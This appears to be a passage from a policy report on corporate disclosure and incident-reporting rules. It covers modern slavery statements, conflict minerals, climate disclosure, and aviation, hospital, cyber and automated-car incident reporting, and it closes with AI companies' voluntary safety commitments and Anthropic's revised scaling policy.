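Reform has been slow. In 2020 the UK Government promised to change the law "when parliamentary time allows". A House of Lords committee criticised the law again in 2024. According to BIICL's *Strengthening transparency in supply chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, the government accepted most of the two reviews' recommendations but acted only on the parts that needed no legislation, such as new guidance.

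The Immigration and Asylum Bill, introduced in June 2026, would make disclosure on six topics compulsory, including due diligence and training. It would also allow penalties of up to £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum would be nearly 3 per cent of turnover for a business at the £36 million threshold, and £100 million for a retailer with sales of £10 billion. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

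A penalty gives a company a reason to report even if its customers never read the statement. But in Gujarat, at least a quarter of plants filed no audit, although the regulator could cut off their electricity. The UK bill on modern slavery reporting also does not require due diligence, according to Linklaters' *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting*, so a company could probably comply by admitting how little it does.

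The cost of the reform is also largely unknown. The government's reviewer rated the bill's impact assessment "not fit for purpose" in August 2026 (Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026)). It said, among other complaints, that the Home Office had not sufficiently explained its assumptions about costs to business (EIN's *RPC gives 'red', 'not fit for purpose' rating for two measures*). The rating concerns the quality of the analysis, not the merits of the policy.

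### Tracing minerals from Congo

The American rule on conflict minerals comes from section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which also contains the mine-safety rule. Congress hoped that publicity would cut the income of armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

The rule applies to SEC-registered companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. Each must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country. If they may have, it must try to trace them and describe its efforts in a report. A company that discovers it has been buying from an armed group only has to report it and faces no sanction (Kavanagh, in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*).

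Most companies that file conflict minerals disclosures never find out whether their minerals financed armed groups. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has checked samples of the filings. The figures below come from GAO (2016) and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

| | 2015 filings | 2023 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a preliminary view of the minerals' origin | 49% | 63% |
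| Could not establish the source after due diligence | 67% | 62% |
| Could not tell after due diligence whether armed groups benefited | about 97% | about 85% |

The samples are small, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points in 2023, so the change in the second row may be due to chance.

Every company in the 2023 sample that reached a conclusion about armed groups reported that the groups had not benefited. Dye's theory predicts this pattern, since a company with bad news can pass for one of the many that do not know. But much of the ignorance is real, because smugglers carry gold out of Congo easily and refiners can destroy the evidence of its origin by melting it. The US Commerce Department also could not determine which smelters' minerals had financed armed groups.

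The rule also discouraged companies from reporting good news. Under guidance from 2014, a company needs an outside audit only if it chooses to describe its products as "DRC conflict free". Unravelling starts when the companies with the best news disclose it, but here those companies had to pay for an audit first.

### Violence and lost work

GAO found no evidence that the rule reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared the territories most exposed to the rule with less exposed ones, month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. Violence spread in the exposed territories with small informal gold mines, but not around tin, tantalum or tungsten mines.

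Armed groups had a reason to move to gold, because it is harder to trace and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule does not cover. A study published in 2023 found that the Dodd-Frank Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. It also found evidence of job losses at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, which may have made joining an armed group more attractive.

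The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cite further harm in a letter asking President Trump to end or loosen the rule. They quote research by Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim that found more looting of civilians, and a 2014 *Washington Post* report that the law had pushed millions of miners and their families deeper into poverty. A Rwandan minister had told Congress that companies were creating an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one, because avoiding the region was easier than checking its mines.

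The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results. One reason for caution is that much of the violence after 2017 came from new or revived armed groups. If some of these groups grew near gold mines for reasons unrelated to the rule, GAO would have wrongly attributed their violence to it. But the 2023 study covers only the period through 2016 and still found an increase.

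The rule's defenders can point to the other three minerals, tin, tantalum and tungsten. In a 2017 cable, the State Department credited tracing schemes with reducing armed groups' presence around their mines. A 2023 survey found armed interference at 35 per cent of small mines for these minerals and 55 per cent of small gold mines, though the gap may have other causes. This progress was fragile, and UN investigators reported in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. There is strong evidence that the rule did not bring peace and fairly good evidence that it moved some of the fighting to gold.

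### What a government may force a company to say

American business groups challenged the conflict minerals rule in court and won on one point. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, governments have had more freedom to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts apply a stricter test to other compelled statements.

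The rule originally required a company to state in its report and on its website when it had not found a product to be "DRC conflict free". A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014, and again in 2015, that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The court did not consider the label a neutral fact, because a company using it would be confessing to some of the blame for a war. It left the duties to investigate and report in place.

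*Washington Post v. McManus* shows that a disclosure law can fail in court even when it requires only plain facts. After Russian operators interfered in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites to publish who had bought political advertisements on them and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for them, partly because the law placed the burden on publishers rather than advertisers. The law was also poorly suited to its purpose, because it covered paid advertisements, while the Russian operators had relied mainly on unpaid posts.

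The decision applied only to the news organisations that sued, and American courts are especially protective of the press. A maker of cars or software would have a weaker case against reporting its own accidents. Even so, a law is less likely to be struck down if it requires the date of an accident, the product and the injury than if it requires the company to declare the product unsafe. The Maryland case also suggests that sending records to officials instead of the public does not remove the constitutional problem.

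### Rules that the regulator gave up

In April 2017, after the final judgment in the conflict minerals case, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that left out the due diligence part of their reports. This guidance does not bind the commissioners, and staff described it to GAO as temporary. It was still in place when reports were due in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*.

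Most companies kept filing the full report anyway. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* attributes this to habit and to confusion about how to apply the guidance. Companies also told GAO that their customers cared about responsible sourcing. An estimated 94 per cent of the companies that filed in 2023 had carried out due diligence.

But a company that stops filing also drops out of that percentage. The number of filings fell 24 per cent, from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose by 12 filings in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain part of the fall. Industry representatives told GAO that some companies may also have stopped filing because they thought the SEC was unlikely to punish them.

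Ending the rule outright is harder. The president can have the SEC revise or waive it for up to two years for national security reasons. To terminate it without a new law, he must certify to Congress that armed groups no longer take part in and profit from the trade, which would be hard to reconcile with the survey of mines. The committee leaders' letter also cites an estimate that the rule cost companies $709 million and took six million staff hours. That estimate dates from 2015, when companies were still setting up their systems, so it is a poor guide to what ending the rule would save them now.

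The SEC abandoned its climate rule before any company had complied with it. The rule would have made listed companies disclose climate risks and, in many cases, greenhouse gas emissions. Commissioners adopted it in March 2024 by three votes to two, along party lines (Ballotpedia). The table lists what happened after that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2024 | SEC pauses the rule while courts consider challenges to it |
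| 27 March 2025 | SEC votes to stop defending it |
| September 2025 | Appeals court refuses to decide the case until the SEC defends the rule or reconsiders it |
| 29 May 2026 | SEC proposes to rescind it |
| 3 August 2026 | Public comment period closes, with a final decision still to come |

The SEC asked the Eighth Circuit to rule on its climate disclosure rule, which it no longer defended. The court answered that deciding whether to keep the rule was "the agency's responsibility" (Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Orders SEC to Either Defend Climate Disclosure Regulation*). To repeal the rule, the SEC therefore had to publish its reasons and invite objections.

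One of the SEC's reasons for proposing to rescind its climate disclosure rules was that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026)). This is an objection to the broad approach itself, which uses disclosure to change corporate behaviour. Supporters of rescission also cite an estimated saving of more than $7.9 billion (West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*). Public pension managers replied that the rule would give investors valuable information they cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick (2026), *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

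Even if the SEC rescinds its climate disclosure rules, large companies may still have to report much of the same information. California law set a deadline of 10 August 2026 for many large companies doing business there to disclose emissions, regardless of the SEC's decision, and other states are considering similar laws (Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026)). A state law can remain in force after federal policy changes unless federal law overrides it. Whether federal law will override state laws on AI is also unsettled.

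### The EU narrows its directives

The European Union adopted its second reporting directive in 2022 and its due diligence directive in 2024. By early 2025, the European Commission was already proposing to cut both back in a package known as the Omnibus. A new coalition of conservative and right-wing parties set the European Parliament's position, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). The changes took effect in March 2026.

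The reporting directive now applies to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million (Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I* (2026)). The Commission had expected the original version to cover about 50,000 companies. It later proposed exempting about 80 per cent of them, which would have left roughly 10,000, and the final text exempted even more (ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package*).

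The due diligence directive now applies to EU companies starting at 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover (DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million, but no company had to comply with that version before it was changed. Companies now have until July 2029 to comply, and fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (CDX (2026)).

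The Commission argued that the rules cost too much and made European companies less competitive. It was also concerned about small suppliers, which the directives did not cover directly but which received long questionnaires from their large customers. But the European Central Bank warned in 2025 that exempting so many companies would leave banks and investors with less data for judging climate risks.

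Both arguments have some merit. The British carbon rule cut emissions with no significant change in companies' gross margins, but it required companies to report little more than a few totals, while the EU's standards cover many subjects in detail. The companies that remain in scope are the largest, so they account for a larger share of emissions and workers than their number suggests. But the abuses that due diligence is meant to find often happen at small suppliers, and a customer that sends fewer questionnaires will know less about those suppliers.

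### Open repeal and quiet neglect

Supporters of these laws at least had warning that the laws were under threat. Sixteen months after the SEC stopped defending its climate rule, it was still collecting objections, and investor advocates were questioning whether the reversal was legal (Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*). The EU needed votes in both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, to change its laws. By contrast, Finnair's old climate target simply dropped out of its financial statements, and the asset managers' alliance removed its members' targets from its website.

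A slow and public repeal does not ensure disclosure in the meantime. The climate rule remained formally in place for more than two years without producing any reports. The pause in April 2024 had already given its opponents most of what they wanted.

A government can leave a disclosure law unenforced without announcing, or even making, a decision to do so. For example, no British minister ever had to defend leaving the Modern Slavery Act unenforced. A business that published no statement was breaking the law, but it was no more likely to be challenged than a company that let a climate target lapse. A later government cannot revive a company's pledge, but it can start enforcing an old law. To do that, it would need to know which companies the law covers, so that it could identify those that had not published a statement.

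## Incident reporting in aviation, medicine, cybersecurity and self-driving cars

Anyone with a list of the companies expected to publish a yearly statement can see which ones haven't. A missing incident report is harder to spot, because outsiders may not know that anything happened. The company often learns of an incident first, and its report can help a regulator fine it or a victim sue it. The American reporting systems for aviation, hospitals, cybersecurity and self-driving cars all have to overcome both problems.

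### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. They told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines.

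Compulsory reporting did not cover the earlier flight because nothing had gone visibly wrong. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, and of certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates and publishes the probable cause, but it does not regulate airlines; the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does.

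The FAA wanted to hear about near misses too, and in 1975 it announced a voluntary reporting programme. But a pilot who reports mishearing an instruction may be admitting that she broke a rule to the agency that can suspend her licence. The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research organisation with no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, according to the FAA, which still pays for most of it. NASA removes the names of people and companies before it shares a report.

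Pilots who report also get legal protection. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can put the violation on record, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no accident or crime and did not reveal incompetence, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

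The FAA's safe harbour for pilots reduces the downsides of reporting and also makes it risky not to report, because a pilot who says nothing has no immunity if the FAA finds out about the incident. Many other safe harbours only reduce the downsides of reporting.

The same feature makes the number of reports useless for measuring danger. Suppose 1,000 crews a year misread a certain instruction and 100 of them report it. If the FAA started punishing the mistake more often, 200 crews might report it to get the immunity, doubling the number of reports even though flying was no more dangerous. Accident rates come instead from the compulsory reports, because crashes are hard to conceal.

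NASA (2017) describes the voluntary system as a way to generate hypotheses and pick up "weak" signals. Its analysts, who have flown more than 175,000 hours in total (NASA, *ASRS Program Briefing*), read the reports for hazards that someone could remove. One clear account of a confusing instruction may be enough to get it rewritten, even if the confusion is rare. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have improved too, so nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented.

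A regulator can take part in voluntary reporting if the people reporting trust the arrangement. Airlines run voluntary reporting programmes in partnership with the FAA and usually a union. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators, covering mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers as well as pilots.

### Hospitals

Pilots usually find out when they have strayed from their assigned altitude, but hospital staff may not realise that the treatment, rather than the illness, caused a patient's bleeding or infection. Some harm in hospitals therefore goes unreported even when no one is hiding it.

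The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) measured how much patient harm hospitals' own incident reporting systems miss. Reviewers looked for harm in the medical records of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, and the office then checked whether the hospitals' systems had captured it. In 2012 hospitals had missed 86 per cent of harm events, according to a later HHS OIG memo.

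The office repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025. This time hospitals had missed 49 per cent of harm events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent. The table shows how many events hospitals captured and how many they reported to the authorities, using figures from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

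| | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm events in the survey of hospitals | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital's own systems | 94 |
| Captured, and reportable to federal or state authorities | 15 |
| Reported to them as required | 5 |

The share of events that hospitals captured therefore rose from 14 per cent to between 35 and 51 per cent. Some of the rise may come from a wider definition, since the later study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the new results as similar to those of a decade earlier. It also found that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and that even fewer led to improvements.

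Staff did not record 46 per cent of the missed events because they did not consider them harm, and another 18 per cent because recording them was not standard practice at the hospital. Immunity would do little about either problem, and a clearer list of what counts as harm might help more. But hospitals also failed to report 10 of the 15 known events they were required to report, and a better list would not fix that. With only 15 events, the true rate could be well above or below two-thirds.

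The inspector general could identify unreported incidents only because hospitals keep medical records for other reasons, much as Boudreau could check Bangladeshi factories' injury registers against clinic records.

### Data breaches and cyberattacks

Every American state now requires companies to tell people when their personal data may have been stolen. Customers have no way of noticing the theft themselves, because copying a database leaves the original in place. Once told, they can cancel a card or watch for loans in their names. Companies may also spend more on security to avoid having to notify customers.

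Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the states' different starting dates to test whether these laws work. They estimated from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. This effect is modest, and a 2008 draft with fewer years of data found no significant effect. The true effect could be larger, because notification letters may lead people to discover and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

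*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question of whether data breach notification laws work "far from settled". One difficulty is that the laws differ so much. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* points out that some also require notice to a regulator, and that they differ in how they provide for public or private enforcement and in how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

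Investors also want to know about cyber-attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6 per cent when a withheld one was discovered. They inferred that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the worse ones. They also estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was around a 40 per cent chance of one.

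This fits Dye's model, in which managers with bad news stay silent because investors can't tell them from managers who have none. But the gap between the two figures probably exaggerates how much worse the withheld attacks were. Investors may have punished the concealment as well as the attack, and outsiders are more likely to discover a serious attack than a trivial one. The data also omit attacks that nobody discovered.

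Leaving the disclosure decision to managers can also encourage insider trading. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their own company's shares before disclosing a cyberattack when state law clearly required them to report it. When the threshold depended more on their own judgement, they tended to trade on what they knew.

The SEC's rule of July 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but a two-month investigation could delay disclosure by two months without obviously breaking the rule. The attorney general can also postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public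 safety.

Power stations, hospitals and water companies need warnings faster than that, since the same attackers may target them next. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require such organisations to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay than a deadline that starts when a company decides an incident is material.

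More than four and a half years later, nobody yet had to comply. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. Many companies had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden, and the agency held more meetings with them in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

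### Crashes of automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, moved much faster by using its existing power to demand information. On 29 June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, the most serious within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021)). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road.

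Because the order needs no vote in Congress, the agency can also loosen it easily. The version in force since June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, and drops a separate report that had been due after ten days (Mayer Brown, 2025). The most serious crashes are those that kill someone, send anyone to hospital, set off an air bag or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow counts only if the car had an automated driving system. Companies report less serious crashes of these cars once a month, and can leave out some that cause damage of $1,000 or less.

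NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash once it has information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to keep three items confidential, including the description of what happened. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that this description should rarely be secret when the crash took place on a public road.

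Reporting takes fairly little time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates two hours per report and about 19,200 hours a year in total, down from about 31,300 under the earlier version of the requirement. The new total averages about 175 hours for each of 110 companies. NHTSA says the reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations.

### Crashes that Ford did not know about

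A company cannot report a crash it has not heard of. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second a month later when NTSB investigators called.

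Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise. The NTSB found that one of its programmes had recorded the San Antonio car until about five and a half minutes before the crash, and another, which tracked where the driver was looking, until six seconds before. But neither was designed to alert Ford when an air bag went off. The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers, who were distracted and relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk.

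NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that NHTSA's database probably misses some driver-assistance crashes, and recommends that new cars with these systems automatically notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make companies identify crashes whenever they have the technical means. In May 2026 NHTSA kept its definition, saying that it already covers information from any source. This doesn't answer the objection, because the definition doesn't make companies look for information they haven't received. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this weakness when companies have a duty to report but no duty to investigate.

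It also penalises the companies that look hardest for crashes. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes a year. One has good data links and learns of 90, while the other relies on customers' complaints and learns of 20. The public database makes the first look more than four times as dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this. It also warns that companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. As in aviation, rates therefore cannot be calculated from the counts, even though reporting here is compulsory.

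Late reports are another problem. In October 2025 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about numerous crashes it had reported several months or more after they happened (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). Tesla had blamed a fault in its data collection. NHTSA opened an audit because an outsider cannot easily tell such a fault from reluctance to report.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

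Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met California's regulators the day after the crash. Employees had planned to show the regulators a video of the crash instead of explaining what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

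| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends its permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission fines it $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA fines it $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | It admits filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and pays a $500,000 criminal fine |

The fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is very little for General Motors. Losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. The omission was not the only cause, since California also judged the cars unsafe and the business had been losing billions of dollars. Still, misleading a regulator is riskier for a company that needs a permit to operate than for one that doesn't.

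The case against Cruise was also unusually easy to prove, because the car had filmed the crash and the company had handed over the video. Cruise had filed a report, but it was incomplete. Ford broke no rule by learning of its two crashes late, even though three people had died.

### Comparing the systems

| | Aircraft accidents | NASA's voluntary system | Harm in hospitals | Cyberattacks on listed companies | Automated-car crashes |
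|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious injury, major damage or listed incident | Any safety concern | Set by federal and state rules | Incident the company judges material | Crash of a set severity, even if only alleged |
| Deadline | Immediate | Ten days, to earn immunity | Varies | Four business days after that judgement | Five days after notice, or monthly |
| Recipient | NTSB | NASA | Federal or state authorities | Investors, through the SEC | NHTSA |
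| Publicity | Findings published | Published without names | Varies | Public | Public, with some redactions |
| Protection for reporters | NTSB's report is not evidence in damages suits | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Varies | Postponement for national security or public safety | Three items may stay confidential |
| Independent investigation | NTSB | None | Occasional federal studies | None required | NTSB, for selected crashes |
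| Penalty for silence | Fine | None, but no immunity | Varies | SEC enforcement | Up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million |

In most of these systems, the event that triggers a report matters more than the deadline. NHTSA's extension of its deadline from one day to five makes little difference if the maker hears about a crash only after a month, and the four-business-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack starts only when the company concludes that the attack is material. Triggers that depend on judgement miss events that people fail to recognise, as in hospitals, and events that they would rather not acknowledge. A trigger such as an air bag going off avoids both problems, provided that the company has to know when it happens.

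Aviation has a voluntary reporting system alongside a compulsory one. The protection given to crews who report to NASA does not cover accidents. NASA can therefore ask for reports of anything that worried a pilot, without defining it in advance, while the NTSB handles events too serious for voluntary reporting. NHTSA has only a compulsory system. In 2026 some commenters asked it to collect near misses as well, but it refused because of the burden on companies. A voluntary channel would avoid most of that burden but would not show how common near misses are.

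A system like NASA's would be harder to set up for companies than for pilots. A pilot mainly fears losing her licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. A company also fears lawsuits and the reactions of customers and investors, which its regulator cannot control. The critical-infrastructure act partly solves this by protecting companies when they file the reports it requires. It restricts regulators' use of the reports and keeps them out of evidence in court, and CISA will not publish them under the company's name. It is not yet known whether this is enough to make companies candid, because none has yet had to file such a report.

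## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Federal law requires American airlines and carmakers to report their worst accidents, but the companies that build the most powerful AI models began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

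### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signers on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (4 of 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

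The 16 companies scored especially poorly on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. They counted only what companies had published about themselves, not leaks or press reports. But the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company with good security also has reasons not to describe it. Some signers had little to protect, because they largely do not develop their own models. Meta, one of the 11, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

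High scores need similar caution. A company earned a point by publishing a suitable document, so it could raise its score by disclosing more without behaving any better, as companies can with ESG scores. The study also cannot show what signing changed, since OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models without signing. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, but the White House may have started with those already doing the most.

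Four of the indicators cover whether a company shares safety information with other companies and with governments, whether it has a forum for doing so, and whether that forum deals with risks. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, had the six highest overall scores, all of at least 60 per cent. But public documents are weak evidence of whether a company has kept its commitment to share information, because it may not be free to publish what it has told a government or a competitor in confidence. Belonging to a forum gives a company a place to share warnings but doesn't show that it has shared any.

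For the July 2023 signers, the wording also limited the commitments to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had promised nothing about them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing.

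The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports a worse result for human rights. The Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, assessed 200 large technology companies and found that none gave evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering the AI systems it develops, buys or uses. This finding is again based on what companies publish, and "comprehensive" is a demanding standard. Some companies reported assessments but often said little about which systems they had examined or whom those systems might harm.

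At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025, a commitment that was easier to check. Four more companies joined later. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counted twelve companies with a framework like Anthropic's by March 2026. At least eight of the 20 signers therefore had not published such a framework more than a year after the deadline.

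The Seoul signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Keeping this promise would cost much more than keeping a promise to publish a document. Anthropic, one of the signers, had made a similar pledge in 2023.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied the company's safeguards to what its models could do. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stricter filters and better protection against theft. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original pledge to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's safety measures fell behind.

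Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table shows how its position changed.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy the model | May lower safeguards if a competitor reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
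| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause; explain the decision in a risk report | Treat the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise helps much in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case Anthropic was worried about.

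Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. In the simple model of reputation, a company willing to pay at most 8.2 a year to protect its reputation would keep a promise to pause if everyone paused and the cost was 3, but would break it if competitors continued and the cost rose to 20.

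Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said that no single company could provide some of the security that later thresholds might require, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

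Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that a model was dangerous, because doing so could force the company to pause. Polinsky and Shavell found a similar problem with disclosure laws, which can discourage companies from investigating their products. Removing the penalty for an unwelcome finding makes it easier for a company to admit, but the finding then has less effect.

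To compensate, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It would publish a risk report every three to six months, covering public models and some unreleased ones. It would also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Anthropic would have to get outside review only if a report covered models that could dramatically accelerate research and it had removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic would decide whether both conditions applied.

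The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the old pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agreed, and credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to decide whether to pause.

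Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that companies do not yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how willing governments and other companies would be to cooperate. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not keep. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

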